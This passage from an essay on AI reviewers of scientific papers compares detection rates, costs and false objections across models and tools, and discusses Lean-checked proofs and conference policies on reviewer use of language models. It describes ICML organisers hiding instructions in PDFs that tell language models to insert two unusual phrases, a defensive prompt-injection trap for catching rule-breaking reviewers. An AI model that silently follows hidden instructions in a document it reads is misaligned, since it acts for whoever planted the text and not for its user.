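Skepthical had difficulty choosing which numerical statements to check, as well as which citations. Zubeldia and colleagues report that in astrophysics its numerical audit identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the whole system found, and missed the others because it had never selected the affected statements. Its mathematical audit identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. Other models in the system found most of these by reading the whole paper, not by using computer algebra.

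The table compares Claude Opus 4.7 without tools, with tools, and with a system that enforces their use. These first three rows use the same operating instructions, and the last row is a single call to GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt. Rates are percentages, given first for astrophysics, then for machine learning. Costs and times are per astrophysics paper. Those in the first row are typical of the three companies' models, not specific to Claude.

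| Reviewer | Detected | False positives | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, single call | 53.3 / 72.2 | 5.2 / 11.5 | $0.55 | 2 min |
| Claude Code, with tools | 61.0 / 73.3 | 3.5 / 6.8 | $1.73 | 9 min |
| Skepthical, enforced checks | 70.6 / 76.7 | 2.8 / 4.0 | $2.41 | 24 min |
| GPT-5.5, single call | 68.9 / 76.1 | 17.1 / 21.4 | not given | not given |

In astrophysics, adding tools raised detection by 12 percentage points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical ones, the two types that a script can check. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer numerical and mathematical statements, the changes were not statistically significant. Tools didn't help without detailed instructions. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, while a single call to the same model found 36.7%.

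Skepthical also uses models from two other companies, so its improvement over Claude Code can't be attributed to the enforced checks alone. In astrophysics, it was better at finding general errors and citation errors, for which it has to open the cited papers. Claude Code was still better at finding numerical errors.

GPT-5.5 nearly matched Skepthical's detection rates with a short prompt and no tools. An author who only wants to find errors may therefore do just as well with a good model and a page of instructions. However, about one in six of GPT-5.5's objections to clean astrophysics papers was clearly wrong, compared with one in 35 of Skepthical's. This comparison may favor Skepthical, because its own mathematical module judged the objections to equations.

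With four errors per paper, switching from the single call to Skepthical finds about 0.7 more errors for an extra $1.86, or roughly $2.70 per additional error. Refine.ink charged about $50 per paper in Litvak's test. Both prices are low compared with the cost of an hour of a scientist's time, so the number of objections someone has to check will usually matter more than the fee.

Access to a paper's files can matter as much as the ability to run code. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study praised the AI reviewers' inspection of source code in 28 comments. When reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the published algorithm and the code, and found that a reader couldn't tell which version of the method the researchers had run. The expert who rated this criticism was impressed, and said they don't usually read the code because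 it takes too long.

### A proof that a program has checked

Mathematics allows a stricter check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes how OpenAI released a Lean proof in October 2026 with its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, for some fixed δ above zero,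 every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles. An algorithm refutes this if its running time grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ above zero.

A referee who judged the refutation by its plausibility would have expected a mistake, because many results in computer science had assumed that the hypothesis was true. The kernel checks only whether each step of the proof is valid, so its verdict doesn't depend on how plausible the result is, which model wrote the proof, how fluent the accompanying paper is or whether the author is famous. A second language model might accept an invalid step because it shares a misconception with the first, but the kernel would still reject that step.

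Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose the formal version stated only that some function gives the right answer to every 3-SAT puzzle. Lean would accept a proof, but the theorem would be trivial because it doesn't count the steps needed to compute the answer. A faithful version needs correct definitions of the puzzle, of an algorithm and of a step. Someone who knows the subject has to read those definitions, but they are usually much shorter than the proof.

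A formal proof also doesn't show whether the result matters. An algorithm that took, say, 2^(1000n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would be faster than trying every choice only for puzzles with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. It would be useless in practice but important in theory, because of the results that depended on the hypothesis. According to Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The kernel's check didn't require them, but a simpler proof can help people understand why a theorem is true.

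Lean can't check most scientific conclusions. For the study of 200 cells from four mice, it could verify the formula for the design effect, but someone would need data from mice to show that cells from the same mouse resemble one another.

### What specialists know

Kim and colleagues collected 260 comments in which scientists described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that a reviewer didn't know what is normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that people outside the project would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

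A second model could easily make the same criticism, since it follows from general standards of open science, and no calculation would show that it is misplaced. An outsider can still reasonably argue that CERN's custom is bad, but that is an argument with the whole field, and delaying one paper over it would be unfair to the authors.

A careful reader can catch other mistakes by searching the manuscript before the review reaches the authors. In 37 comments, the scientists complained that a reviewer had called something missing when the paper included it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper gives an equation for that correction.

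There is reasonable evidence that people and models together raise more valid points than either does alone. The scientists rated 82% of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made as correct, compared with 84% of those that a human had also made. Among the correct criticisms, 58% of those made only by AI were highly significant, compared with 64% of those a human had also made, so the models mostly added valid but somewhat less important points.

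Biswas and colleagues surveyed reviewers and committee members at the 2026 AAAI conference about its AI reviews. Among respondents, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would struggle to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. The survey recorded opinions about single reviews and did not count errors.

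Human reviewers can miss flaws too. Dudík mentions an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. A person helps most by answering questions that the model can't, and a tired generalist who skims the same PDF adds little.

### Whether reviewers defer to the model

A person who relies on the model's report stops being a separate check. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". The opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion", is to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a study of reviewers at ICLR, notes that research on automation has found both.

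*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large randomised trial with the ICLR 2025 reviewers. A system read their reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. It didn't review the papers or suggest new criticisms. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the revised reviews as more informative.

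Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers left their reviews unchanged. Those who did revise adopted about 2.4 suggestions each, out of the three or four that a typical review received. The suggestions may have been good, or these reviewers may have accepted them too easily. Telling these apart would require including some wrong suggestions and counting how many reviewers adopted them, which this trial did not do.

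Indirect evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited use. Dudík compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, scores under the permissive policy were 0.002 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. In a related comparison of whole papers, the policy made almost no difference to which ones the conference accepted.

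If reviewers often deferred to models that give inflated scores, scores under the permissive policy should have been higher. But the policies changed behaviour less than the organisers intended. Pangram's detector classed 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, and 35% of those under the permissive policy. If the whole effect on scores came from that difference of 13 percentage points, it could be as large as

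0.071 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55

points per affected review without contradicting the data. The trial therefore shows that the choice of policy hardly matters for scores. It can't rule out that reviewers who let a model write their reviews also adopt its judgment.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 84% of the reviewers who had used a language model said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, but about 17% did not stand behind every substantive claim in their own reviews. One said they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". The survey may understate the problem, because people tend to overstate how careful they are and the organisers excluded reviewers they had caught breaking the ban.

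In the AAAI survey, by contrast, only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Those who did not change their evaluation may have been exercising healthy independence, or they may have ignored valid objections. Asking reviewers to record their own assessment before they open the model's report would help distinguish the two and keep the first assessment independent.

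### Who has to check

Conferences mostly deal with these risks by making a named person responsible. Under both of ICML's 2026 policies, reviewers are "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews", and invented content can lead to disciplinary action. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Dudík found that most other large computer science conferences either ban language models in reviewing or allow similarly limited uses.

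These limits are hard to enforce. In the survey, 36.5% of the reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited. To catch people who broke the complete ban, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling language models to include two unusual phrases in the review. They found 398 violators among the authors who were required to review, and rejected 497 of their papers. The method works only if someone uploads the file and pastes in the result without noticing the phrases, so it catches little beyond the most careless reliance on a model.

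Area chairs, who supervise reviewers, weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, had less guidance than reviewers. ICML gave them no specific rules on language models, and 47% of those who answered the survey had used one. Nearly half of those users had used it to combine the reviewers' opinions. A model's judgment can therefore influence the decision even if no reviewer used one.

AAAI officially added an AI review to the human ones. Journals have begun to add AI reports too. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to include Refine.ink's assessments in their submission process.

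Being responsible for a review does not make a reviewer responsible for checking the whole paper. ICML expected its reviewers to read all of the main text but not necessarily the appendices, where machine learning papers often put their proofs and experimental settings. Although a reviewer can face a penalty for repeating a model's false claim about a paper, the rules allow a reviewer to skip the appendix and so miss the same wrong proof that the model missed.
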